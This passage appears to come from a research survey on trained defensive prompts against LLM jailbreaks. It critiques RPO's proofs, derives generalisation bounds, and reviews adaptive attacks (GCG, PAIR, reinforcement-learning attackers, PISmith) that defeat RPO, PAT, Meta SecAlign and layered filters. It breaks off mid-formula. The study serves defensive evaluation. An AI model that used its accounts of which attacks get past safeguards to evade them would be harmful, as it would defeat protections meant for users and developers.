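The RPO analysis scores each answer with a reward between 0 and 1, where a higher reward means a safer answer. Call the training attacker $\tau$ and the new attacker $\zeta$. For a harmful request $\hat{x}$, let $u_\tau(\hat{x})$ be the lowest reward that $\tau$ can force from the undefended model, and $v_\tau(\hat{x})$ the lowest it can force with the suffix in place. Over a set $X$ of $n$ requests, the benefit of the suffix against its training attacker is

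$$\text{Diff}(\tau) = \sum_{\hat{x} \in X} \big[v_\tau(\hat{x}) - u_\tau(\hat{x})\big]$$

(This is a charitable reading. In the paper's own notation, the attacker and the defender choose the same variable from the same set, which would make every difference zero.)

The four results are, in plain terms:

- Proposition 3.1: on the training requests, against the training attacker, the suffix does no harm, so $\text{Diff}(\tau) \ge 0$.
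- Lemma 3.2: the benefit on the training requests is unlikely to be much larger than the benefit on new requests from the same source.
- Proposition 3.3: against a new attacker, the benefit is at least $\text{Diff}(\tau)$ plus the share of requests on which the new attacker is stronger.
- Theorem 3.4: a similar guarantee holds for a new attacker and new requests together.

Proposition 3.1 comes without a proof. It is true if the defender always finds the best suffix and may also choose to add nothing, since adding nothing has a benefit of zero. But RPO always adds 20 tokens and chooses them with a greedy search, so it could find a suffix that is worse than none.

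### The definition assumes transfer

To measure the benefit against a new attacker, one would compare the defended and undefended models under that attacker, which gives $v_\zeta - u_\zeta$ for each request. Zhou and colleagues instead define it as

$$\text{Diff}(\zeta) = \sum_{\hat{x} \in X} \big[v_\tau(\hat{x}) - u_\zeta(\hat{x})\big]$$

The defended model still faces the training attacks, and only the undefended model faces the new ones. An invented case with one request shows the effect:

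| Lowest reward | No suffix | With suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training attacker | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| New attacker | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The suffix does nothing against the new attacker, so its true benefit is zero. The paper's definition gives a benefit of $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, more than the benefit of 0.3 against the attacker the suffix was trained on. A stronger new attacker would increase the calculated benefit further.

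This explains the odd form of Proposition 3.3, which adds a positive term whenever the new attacker is stronger. Zhou and colleagues interpret the result to mean that the suffix may work less well against a stronger attacker. That is a sensible expectation, but their formula implies the opposite.

The proposition is also false under its own definition. In the example, its lower bound on the benefit is $0.3 + 1 = 1.3$, but the benefit as defined is 0.7. The bound can also fail when the training attacker is the stronger one. Swapping the two rewards in the "no suffix" column makes the benefit 0.7 against the training attacker and 0.3 against the new one, where the lower bound is 0.7. The error is in the last line of the proof, which replaces the difference in reward with a count of the requests on which the new attacker is stronger.

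Theorem 3.4 inherits these problems and adds another. With $p$ as the probability that the new attacker is stronger on a random request, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{Diff}(\text{new requests}, \zeta) \;\ge\; \text{Diff}(X, \tau) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} + np$$

For 25 requests and $p = 0.5$, the last term is 12.5. The left side is an average difference between two rewards, so it cannot exceed 1. The factor $n$ looks like a mistake, because the average of a quantity that equals 1 with probability $p$ is $p$, not $np$. But even with that corrected, the bound would still improve as the new attacker gets stronger.

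If a new attacker has no options that the training attacker lacked, it provably can't do more damage to the defended model than the training attacker could. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call this a foreseen adversary, and call an adversary unforeseen if it has all the training attacker's options and more. RPO's objective allows the attacker any text, which technically makes every jailbreak foreseen, but the algorithm uses only three attack methods, so persuasion, for example, is still unforeseen.

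None of this affects RPO's measured results, but nothing supports the paper's claim that its objective is guaranteed to improve robustness to unseen attacks.

### How many requests would a guarantee need?

Dai and colleagues divide the gap between performance in training and performance against a new attacker into two parts. One comes from training on only a sample of requests, and the other from the change of attacker. Lemma 3.2 concerns the first part, which statistics can help with.

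The lemma relies on McDiarmid's inequality, which requires that swapping one request for another changes the average benefit by at most $1/n$. This holds if the suffix is fixed before the requests are drawn, or if the defender picks a separate best suffix for each request, as in Zhou and colleagues' formula. But the RPO algorithm chooses one suffix based on all 25 requests, so swapping one request can change the suffix and therefore the result on every other request.

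The standard remedy is a union bound. For one fixed prompt, the chance that its true ASR exceeds its measured ASR by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. A prompt of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $|\mathcal{V}|$ can take $|\mathcal{V}|^L$ forms, so the chance that at least one of them is this misleading is at most $|\mathcal{V}|^L e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

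$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{L \ln|\mathcal{V}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, use this formula for prompts that turn a vision-language model into an image classifier. For RPO, with 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000, 25 requests and 95% confidence, it gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{207.5 + 3.0}{50}} \approx 2.05$$

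ASR lies between 0 and 1, so a limit of 2.05 on the gap rules out nothing. The table shows the requirement for each way the developer might choose the prompt.

| Defensive prompt | Gap with 25 requests | Requests needed for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any 20 tokens, chosen using the requests | 2.05 | 10,500 |
| Any 15 tokens, chosen using the requests | 1.78 | 7,900 |
| Short readable sentence, chosen using the requests | 0.64 | 1,000 |
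| Fixed before the requests are drawn | 0.24 | 150 |

The third row uses an idea from Akinwande and colleagues, which is to weight each token string by the probability $P(d)$ that a language model assigns to it, rather than treating all strings as equally plausible. The term $L \ln|\mathcal{V}|$ then becomes $-\ln P(d)$, which is small for short, natural text. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, the classifier's error was at most 32% under a bound of this kind, within about 6 points of the true figure.

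Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, note that the earlier method gives empty guarantees with fewer than about 1,000 examples. They tightened the guarantees by giving the language model a short description of the task before it scored how natural each prompt was. For detecting hate speech, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" then had $-\ln P(d) = 17.4$, the value used in the table. With 160 examples, their method guaranteed an error below 46.8% at 90% confidence, and the error on test data was 11.2%. A much longer prompt, chosen purely for accuracy, made fewer errors in training (8.7%) but more on test data (14.1%), and its guarantee was empty.

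RPO's suffix can't benefit from this because it is gibberish, and a language model assigns gibberish a very low probability. ICAG's rules are readable, but each additional rule lowers the text's probability and so weakens the guarantee. Learned vectors, such as those DRO uses, can take infinitely many values, so one cannot count them.

The last row of the table is the most useful for a developer, because it shows that testing a finished prompt on 150 fresh requests gives the same guarantee as training it on 10,500. If the developer uses the fresh requests to pick the best of ten finished prompts, the number needed rises only to about 265. A loose bound therefore means only that the performance of RPO's suffix on its 25 training requests can't rule out overfitting, not that the suffix has overfitted.

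All these figures assume independent requests from one source and an attack procedure that stays the same. PAT violates the first assumption in training, because its shared attack string makes the outcomes dependent on each other. The second assumption means that results of this kind don't cover a changed attack procedure. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) gives a guarantee for training against an imperfect attack program, but only for future attacks by that same program. The paper leaves attackers that change over time, and whole families of attack programs, as open questions.

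### Treating families as the sample

One could get a guarantee for new families by treating each family as a single observation. Research on domain generalisation, which trains a model on data from several sources and tests it on a new one, often takes this approach. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), for example, assumes that the training and test sources are random draws from one larger distribution and looks for models that do well on most draws.

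Suppose a developer fixes a prompt, draws $k$ attack families at random and finds that the prompt holds against all of them, with "holds" defined in advance as, say, an ASR below 10%. If a share $q$ of all families can break the prompt, this happens with probability $(1-q)^k$. The largest $q$ that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-q)^k = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

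| Families tested, with no failures | Share of all families that could still break the prompt |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

In Mo and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, PAT's prefix held against four attack families that were not used in training. Even taken at face value, those results leave open the possibility that more than half of all families could still break it. A single failure also raises the upper limit on that share considerably. With nine families tested, the limit is 28% if the prompt holds against all of them and 43% if it fails against one.

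Families used in training don't count towards $k$, because the search chose the prompt for its success against them. They would require applying the union bound again, with families in place of requests. With RPO's three training families, the bound would allow a gap of 5.9. A gap of 0.1 would need about 10,500 families, far more than anyone has invented. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) similarly describes estimates of risk across all possible sources as uninformative for practical numbers of training sources.

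Real attack families aren't drawn at random. Researchers test the ones that have public code and run automatically, which favours well-known methods. Attackers choose whichever family works best and invent new ones because the old ones have stopped working, so the next family is likely to be more dangerous than a random one.

Attack families are also related, as TAP is to PAIR, so testing against both gives less evidence than testing against two independently drawn families. But relatedness can also help the defender. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks can be explained as combinations of a few skills already present in older ones, and that the explanation improves as more skills are known. They found that training on varied combinations of these skills made models substantially more robust to unseen attacks, and that covering more skills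 was important, not just adding more data. If this is right, transfer depends on whether the training attacks cover the skills that a new attack uses. That is a more plausible basis for a guarantee than random sampling, though a developer still can't know that the next jailbreak won't use a new skill.

### Bounds that measure how different the new attack is

Another approach is to drop the assumption of random draws and include the difference between attackers in the bound. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which trains image classifiers on attacks made against other models, gives a result of this form:

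$$\text{new error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \text{disc} + \text{terms that shrink with more data}$$

Two models may agree at a different rate on the new attacks than on the training attacks. The discrepancy, disc, is the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs of possible models. If it is small, models that usually agree on the training attacks also usually agree on the new ones.

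With defensive prompts, disc could easily reach its maximum of 1. One prompt might make the model refuse only requests containing gibberish, while another makes it refuse everything. The two would agree on every GCG attack and disagree on every persuasion attack, so disc would be 1 and the bound would give no guarantee. This is true even if the developer chooses neither prompt, as long as both are among the options.

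Dai and colleagues instead measure how far an attacker can move the model's internal features, $h$. If $T(x)$ is everything the new attacker can turn input $x$ into, the variation is

$$V(h,T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|\Big]$$

The gap due to the change of attacker is at most a constant times $V(h,T)$. To use this bound, the developer has to know $T$ or assume that small variation under the training attacks implies small variation under the new ones. The idea works reasonably well for images, where new attacks still have to leave the picture recognisable. Dai and colleagues reduced variation under the training attacks and improved robustness to several unseen kinds. A jailbreaker, however, can replace the whole message, so $V$ would be about as large as the model's features allow.

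### A positive result for longer suffixes

Fu and colleagues prove a narrower result about one kind of attack, the adversarial suffix. They argue that the length of the suffixes used in training, $M_{\text{train}}$, needs to grow only with the square root of the length of the suffixes used in testing, $M_{\text{test}}$. If the test suffixes have four times as many tokens, the training suffixes need to be only twice as long.

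The proof concerns a much simpler system than a chat model. A transformer with a single linear attention layer reads $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem, each with $d$ input features, and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker appends $M$ further examples and may shift the inputs of each by a limited distance. After adversarial training, the error under attack is at most

$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

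The last term stays the same size if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}$. The result requires a special starting point for the weights, infinitely long training in infinitely small steps, suffixes that are not much longer than the original input, and an attacker whose permitted shift grows with $\sqrt{d}$. The training also minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the worst-case loss itself is too hard to analyse.

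Even then, the guarantee is weak. The full version of the bound is always above $2\,\text{Tr}(\Lambda)$, where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. A model that always answers zero has an error of only $\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Tr}(\Lambda)$ under any attack. The theorem therefore describes how the bound on the error changes with suffix length, but it can't show that the trained model performs well.

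The experiments are more persuasive. Fu and colleagues applied weight-level adversarial training to five open chat models, using GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. ASR under GCG rose with the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M$ is the suffix length, with correlations above 0.7 on all five models. Training on 20-token suffixes cut ASR by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with suffixes six times as long. On Vicuna-7B, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes.

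These correlations don't show that the relationship follows a square root, since any ratio that rises with the test length and falls with the training length would probably correlate with ASR too. The reported statistical significance is also overstated, because the 48 results for each model and attack come from only six training runs.

The pattern was less consistent for other suffix attacks. On Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST and 0.0 for GCQ. Fu and colleagues suggest that training against a single attack may not generalise well to unseen ones, and that developers may need to train against several.

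They also tested two attacks that don't use suffixes: PAIR, and DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction.

| ASR by length of training suffix | No training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR on Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception on Vicuna-7B | 76% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception on Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

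Training on gibberish suffixes clearly helped against both new families of attack. The theorem doesn't explain why, because the only property of the training attack it varies is suffix length, and training on 5-token suffixes protected against PAIR about as well as training on 50-token ones.

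## What happens when the attacker works against the finished prompt?

A defensive prompt stops fewer attacks once attackers can search against it, but estimates of the drop vary widely. Zhou and colleagues let GCG adapt to the finished RPO suffix and measured an attack success rate of 1%. Nasr and colleagues attacked RPO with GCG in 2025 and measured 96%.

### The developers' own tests

The table compares static attacks with adaptive ones. The RPO tests use JailbreakBench and the PAT tests use AdvBench.

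| | No defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO on Vicuna-13B, PAIR | 82% | 16% | 20% |
| RPO on Vicuna-13B, GCG | 58% | 0% | 1% |
| RPO on Llama-2-7B, PAIR | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| RPO on Llama-2-7B, GCG | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| PAT on Vicuna-7B, GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% |
| PAT on Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% |
| PAT on Vicuna-7B, PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% |
| PAT on Vicuna-7B, TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% |
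| PAT on Llama-2-7B, GCG | 36% | 0% | 12% |
| PAT on Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| PAT on Llama-2-7B, PAIR | 60% | 1% | 15% |
| PAT on Llama-2-7B, TAP | 47% | 1% | 13% |

In the RPO test, GCG tried 256,000 candidates per request. PAIR made up to 90 attempts per request, in 30 parallel conversations of up to three rounds. Mo and colleagues list smaller general budgets for their attacks (100 epochs for GCG and five rounds for PAIR), but don't say whether they used the same budgets in the adaptive tests.

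RPO's figures barely change. The rise for PAIR on Vicuna is four requests out of 100, which could easily be chance, and the Llama-2 results are almost uninformative because the attacks hardly worked on the model even without the suffix. Both attack methods were in RPO's training pool, so this test doesn't show how well the suffix works against an adaptive attack from a held-out family.

Zhou and colleagues also tailored their attack more closely to a rival defense than to RPO. The rival was a filter that blocks unnatural text, and they attacked it with a version of GCG designed to produce more natural text, which raised ASR on Vicuna from 1% to 14%. They tested RPO by rerunning ordinary GCG with the suffix in place. An attack designed around the suffix might have done better.

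PAT weakened much more under adaptive attack. Averaged over the four attacks, ASR on Vicuna was 74.5% without a defence and, with PAT, 2.3% under static attack and 24.8% under adaptive attack. On Llama-2 the averages were 40.8%, 1.0% and 12.3%. Even under adaptive attack, PAT blocked about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on each model, which would be useful if it held against stronger attackers.

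These tests include held-out attack families, since PAT trains only against GCG-type suffixes. On Vicuna, the prefix prevented 75% of adaptive GCG's successes, 73% of PAIR's, 67% of TAP's and 49% of AutoDAN's. It protected about as well against PAIR as against GCG, the family used in training, but noticeably less well against AutoDAN.

It isn't clear what made the PAIR and TAP attacks adaptive. Both methods normally revise their prompts based on the target's replies, so running them against the defended model would already be adaptive. Perhaps the static test reused prompts written for the model without the prefix, or perhaps the adaptive test showed the attacker model the prefix. In the first case, an attacker could reach 21% without knowing the prefix.

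### A stronger test of RPO

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most of them found attack success rates near zero. The paper is on the programme of the USENIX Security 2026 conference.

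RPO was the only defensive prompt among the 12 that came from adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues attacked it in two ways, using requests from HarmBench:

| Type of attacker | Access | ASR against RPO |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | The defended system's answers and token probabilities, and a description of the defence | 98% |
| Gradient-based search (GCG) | The model's gradients | 96% |

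The researchers checked successful attacks by hand, so these figures are unlikely to be the result of a lenient judge. Unlike the groups that had previously compared RPO and PAT, they had no defence of their own to promote. They did want to show that existing evaluations are too weak, and they chose the attacks they expected to work best against each defence, but choosing attacks this way is reasonable when looking for the worst case.

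GCG belongs to RPO's training pool and the reinforcement-learning attacker does not, yet the two did almost equally well. With enough effort, an attack from a family the suffix was trained against got through nearly every time, so poor transfer to unseen attacks can't be the whole problem.

This is a particular problem for min-max training. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on fixed attacks fails. They say that only training that optimises attacks inside the loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack used. RPO regenerates its GCG attacks during training, so by their account it should have had some robustness to GCG. The most likely explanation is that its inner search was too weak.

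Data Sentinel, another of the 12 defences, is a prompt-injection detector that its developers fine-tuned with a minimax objective. The attacks bypassed it too, in every case.

### Which model did they attack?

Nasr and colleagues don't name the model that RPO was protecting. They mention "a closed-source base model with no safety alignment", but this is probably the attacker, because the phrase comes in a passage on how the attacker learns. If it were the target, the result would mean much less, since a suffix can't do much to strengthen refusals in a model that was never trained to refuse.

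They write that they followed the original evaluation protocol, which suggests they used one of the models in the RPO paper. Which one matters, because Zhou and colleagues trained the suffix on Llama-2-7B. A test on Llama-2 would show the suffix at its best, while a test on Vicuna would show how well it transfers to a weakly trained model.

The paper also gives no ASR for the same attackers on the same model without RPO. If that ASR was 100%, the suffix stopped 2% to 4% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Nasr and colleagues report no measurable difference in the types of attack that succeeded with and without the prompting defences, which suggests that RPO didn't force the attacker to change approach.

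### How can the same attack score 1% and 96%?

Some of the gap comes from the choice of requests. In the original paper, RPO also did worse on HarmBench than on JailbreakBench, but GCG's ASR on HarmBench was at most 17.7% with the suffix in place, which still leaves a gap of 78 points.

The two groups may also have used different models, judges and suffixes. Nasr and colleagues don't say whether they used the published suffix or trained a new one.

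The strength of the search is probably the largest factor. The researchers don't state how long they ran GCG against RPO, but they describe their general approach as tuning and scaling existing methods. Their ASR of 96% with a defence in place is far above the 65.6% that Zhou and colleagues got with GCG even on undefended Vicuna. Either the attack was much stronger than the standard version, or the target was unusually easy to break.

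More attempts raise ASR even if the search method is no better. If the defended model complies on 1% of independent attempts at a request, an attacker succeeds 60% of the time with 90 attempts and 99.97% of the time with 800.

Real attackers can improve faster than this because they learn from their failures. Nasr and colleagues report that their reinforcement-learning attacker did badly at first but improved dramatically after a few rounds. Against Data Sentinel it improved suddenly, and a test that ended just before then would have made the defence look nearly perfect.

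The same thing has happened with a prompt-injection defence, Meta SecAlign, which fine-tunes a model to ignore instructions hidden in its data. *SecOPD* (2026) compares three attacks on it:

| | No defence | Meta SecAlign | SecOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static attacks | 99.4% | 28.9% | 1.3% |
| Basic adaptive attack | 99.0% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PISmith, a trained attacker | 97.9% | 94.0% | 9.0% |

The basic adaptive attack did worse than the static ones against Meta SecAlign, so an adaptive attack isn't necessarily a strong one. A developer who had run only that test would have reported a 5.5% attack success rate for a defence that a better attacker beats 94% of the time. RPO's 1% could well be low because the attack used to test it was also weak.

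The last column is more encouraging for defenders, because it shows that a defense can hold up against a strong attacker. SecOPD, the paper's own method, also changes the model's weights, and its ASR stayed at 9.0% against a PISmith attacker trained separately to beat it. Nobody has yet reported a comparable result for a trained defensive prompt, and nobody seems to have repeated the adaptive tests on RPO or PAT in 2026.

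### Can the prompt stay secret?

Mo and colleagues assume that key parts of the defence stay hidden. This fits many deployments, since companies hide their system prompts and model weights. Without access to these, an attacker cannot run GCG directly on the defended model.

Keeping the prefix secret doesn't rule out attackers who learn from the system's replies. They don't need to guess the prefix, which nobody could do, because a 15-token prefix has about 225 bits of possible variation, as much as a strong encryption key. They only need an input that draws out a harmful answer, and every reply gives them some information about which inputs come close.

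The reinforcement-learning attack on RPO is partial evidence for this. The attacker read a description of the method, saw the system's responses and used the probabilities of particular tokens, but didn't need the model's gradients. An ordinary chat window doesn't show those probabilities, so the 98% may not carry over to attacks typed into a public chatbot.

MELON, a prompt-injection defence, allows a more direct comparison. It runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task and relies on the attacker not knowing about it. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

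Keeping a defensive prompt secret may also be difficult, since models sometimes mention the RPO suffix in their answers. Mo and colleagues promote PAT as a prefix that a defender can generate once and use on many models, but each additional user makes a leak more likely. Their code is public, so an attacker could train a similar prefix on an open model, search for jailbreaks that beat it, and try them against the secret prefix. Neither group has tested how well this would work.

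Some developers test their defences without relying on secrecy. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes attacks that explicitly account for the deployed defences, "to avoid security through obscurity". A developer can still hide the prompt after such a test, and would then know how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

### A prompt as one layer among several

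Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that RPO doesn't usually make a model fully robust, and suggest combining it with other defences. *ATTCK-R* (2026) tests attacks on a single prompt-based layer. It notes that commercial systems typically add filters and monitoring, and leaves open how well the attacks would work against that combination.

Adding a filter could in principle stop many more attacks. If the prompt and the filter each let through 20% of attacks and fail independently, only 4% get past both. But an adaptive attacker looks for inputs that beat both at once, so the failures may not be independent.

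Nasr and colleagues tested some combinations, but only against prompt injection and with hand-written prompts. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. PIGuard is a separate model that filters the input. Meta SecAlign, in these tests, was a version of Llama-3.3-70B. The search could use up to 800 queries on each of 80 test cases.

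| | ASR | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 14 | 56.7% |
| with Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 39.2% |
| with Prompt Sandwiching | 100% | 17 | 53.6% |
| with PIGuard | 61% | 45 | 30.9% |
| Meta SecAlign | 96% | 37 | 73.2% |
| with Spotlighting | 99% | 37 | 68.0% |
| with Prompt Sandwiching | 99% | 37 | 79.4% |
| with PIGuard | 64% | 93 | 38.1% |

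Adding a prompt gave no protection on either model. The filter helped but also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Combining the filter with the fine-tuned model gave an attack success rate of 64%, about the same as the 61% for the filter alone, so the layers' effects didn't multiply as the simple calculation assumes.

In the same experiments, Spotlighting did help on GPT-5 Mini, lowering ASR from 75% to 47%. That drop is too large to attribute to chance in a sample of 80 cases. Prompt Sandwiching lowered ASR only to 69%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, which fits their other three models but seems too strong for this one. They ran the search only once per case and expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, so the advantage may be temporary.

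None of this tests a trained prompt as one layer of a defense. An RPO suffix might work better than Spotlighting, or it might fail on the same inputs as the model's own safety training, since it seems to work largely by strengthening that training. Testing the model, the filter and both together, with and without the suffix, would show which happens.

### Does it at least make attacks more expensive?

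A defence that always fails eventually can still be worthwhile if it makes attackers work harder. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left this out. They gave the attacker a large computing budget and tested only whether it could succeed, because they don't consider a defence secure if a day of computation on a cluster of graphics cards can break it. That standard is sensible for determined attackers, but many people who try jailbreaks would not run a cluster for a day.

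The number of attempts an attack needs also matters because a company can watch for repeated attempts. The reinforcement-learning attacker made up to 160 attempts on each case, and a service that suspends accounts after a few dozen suspicious messages would have interrupted it. A prompt that doubled the number of attempts needed would make this monitoring more effective.

The hand-written prompts in the table barely raised the number of queries attackers needed. The median stayed at 14 with Spotlighting on Llama-3.3-70B and at 37 with either prompt on Meta SecAlign. Combining fine-tuning and filtering raised the median from 14 to 93. These medians cover only successful attacks, so they understate how many queries it takes to attack the better-defended systems.

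*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* also reports that weight-level training increases the work an attacker must do. Successful attacks on its defended Qwen3-4B needed a median of 19 iterations, compared with 11 for Meta SecAlign, and the average attack success rate over six adaptive attacks was 2.9%. An iteration means something different for each attack, so 19 iterations isn't necessarily 73% more work than 11. The attacks were also fairly weak, succeeding only about 32% of the time without a defence.

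For RPO and PAT, nobody has published a plot of ASR against the number of attempts on the same model with and without the prompt. Developers would want this plot because it would show whether the prompt makes attackers do more work before they succeed.

A skilled attacker can also share what works, which saves others the effort of finding it. A GCG suffix made for one request may be useless for the next, but a role-play template works for many requests, and anyone can copy it from a website. Making a template harder to develop does little once somebody has posted it.

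The case for defensive prompts is stronger against casual misuse than against experts, but it is still limited. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can be useful against unsophisticated attackers even though experts bypass them, and the same argument could apply to prompts. The static tests are the relevant evidence, because casual users mostly reuse old jailbreaks. The copied AIM template still worked 70% of the time against Vicuna with RPO, while PAT cut AIM's success rate on GPT-4 from 8% to 1%.

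Even an attack that somebody else designed can defeat a simple reminder. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) tests Self-Reminder on three diffusion language models, which fill in gaps throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. With the reminder in place, the paper's attack still succeeded on 69.5% to 72.0% of HarmBench requests, and its success rate on JailbreakBench rose for all three models. The reminder was written by hand, so a prompt trained on such models might do better.

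## Does it help if the defence changes with the input or over time?

Attackers can adapt to a defensive prompt that stays fixed. Researchers have tried to reduce that advantage by generating a new defensive vector for each input, by updating the defence while attacks are under way, and by keeping several prompts to choose from. Unlike RPO, none of these methods runs an inner loop that simulates an attacker during training. The defences that learn during use come closest, because they respond to a real attacker instead of a simulated one.

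### A new vector for each input

In Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization (DDPO), Obidov and colleagues train a small network to produce a different defensive vector for every message. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a layer of the language model. At each layer, compare the last token's activation on harmful prompts with its activation on harmless ones, and pick the layer where the two are least similar on average. In the five models tested, this layer was 62% to 81% of the way through the model.
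2. Run the user's message through the model up to that layer, with an empty placeholder that the other tokens ignore.
3. Feed the last token's activation into the small network, which has two layers and 512 hidden units and outputs one vector.
4. Put this vector in the placeholder's position and let the remaining layers process it along with the message. The model reuses the vector for every token of its answer.

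Only the small network's parameters $\theta$ change in training. With $h(x)$ as the activation for message $x$ and $m_\theta$ as the network, the loss is

$$-\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y^{\text{no}} \mid x,\, m_\theta(h(x)))\big] \;-\; \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(r \mid b,\, m_\theta(h(b)))\big]$$

where $x$ is an attacked harmful request, $b$ a harmless request with good answer $r$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. This resembles the defender's half of PAT's objective, with a generated vector in place of the prefix. The attacker's half is missing. Obidov and colleagues train on 50 GCG and human-written jailbreaks and never regenerate them.

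Seven of the nine input types in the test were absent from training, but most were optimised strings like GCG's, and only PAIR was a new kind of jailbreak in ordinary language. DDPO cut PAIR's average ASR across the five models from 52.8% to 2.1%, almost as low as the 1.1% for human-written jailbreaks, which were used in training. If the figures hold up, this is very good transfer.

To test whether generating a vector for each input matters, the researchers also trained a single fixed vector on the same data and inserted it at the same layer. Each cell gives the average ASR, then the benign pass rate.

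| | No defence | Fixed vector | DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.8%; 94.5% | 12.3%; 98.6% | 0.8%; 97.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.6%; 69.4% | 9.5%; 70.0% | 1.4%; 93.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.4%; 90.9% | 47.2%; 96.0% | 0.7%; 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59.5%; 91.5% | 22.9%; 86.8% | 0.4%; 94.6% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 71.2%; 96.5% | 79.3%; 99.0% | 1.0%; 95.6% |

The gap is very large, but the fixed vector is a suspiciously weak baseline. It made three of the models easier to jailbreak than with no defence. The high benign pass rates on those three suggest that the vector mainly makes the model answer, perhaps because the harmless examples outweighed the harmful ones in the loss. A fixed defence can do better, since DRO's learned vectors brought Vicuna down to 16.2% in the same paper's tests.

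The network is also much larger than the fixed vector. On a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, such as Llama-2-7B, the network has about 4.2 million weights, while the vector has 4,096. Some of DDPO's advantage may therefore come from the extra capacity.

DDPO may work mostly by detecting harmful requests and triggering a refusal. It reads the model at the layer where harmful and harmless requests are easiest to tell apart, and it could do well by learning just two outputs, one that produces refusals and one that produces answers. This would explain why DDPO works on OpenChat, where prompts that rely on the model's own tendency to refuse do badly, and why generating five or ten vectors instead of one made no consistent difference. A simple detector at the same layer, paired with a stock refusal, would be a useful comparison.

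### Can an attacker get round the generated vector?

Obidov and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's weights, but they report no attack optimised against DDPO itself. Such an attack looks feasible because the small network is differentiable, so GCG could search with it in place. The network's only information about a message is the last token's activation at one layer, and an attacker who appends a suffix chooses that token.

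*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) sets up a test of this kind for a related defence that reads activations at a single layer. The attacker knows the detection thresholds and can run 600 iterations of GCG on each prompt. Until somebody tests DDPO this way, its ASR of about 1% can be compared only with the static results for RPO. In later tests by Nasr and colleagues, GCG beat RPO 96% of the time.

DDPO is dynamic only in that its vector changes with the input. The network stays the same after training, so the same message always gets the same vector, and an attacker can probe the defence repeatedly, as they could a fixed prompt.

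### Learning while the attack is under way

*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defence meant to improve while attacks such as PAIR are refining their prompts. A small language model rewrites each message before it reaches the target model.

The rewriter first learns to recover the plain harmful request from a jailbroken version. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for rewrites that lead the target to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well. The researchers prepared the training attacks against undefended models, so no attacker adapts to the rewriter at this stage.

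The rewriter keeps learning after deployment. If the target's answer contains any of 208 stock refusal phrases, the system treats the message as harmful and adjusts the rewriter to make refusal more certain. The reward for this update is

$$R = S(y, y^{\text{no}}) - \alpha\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

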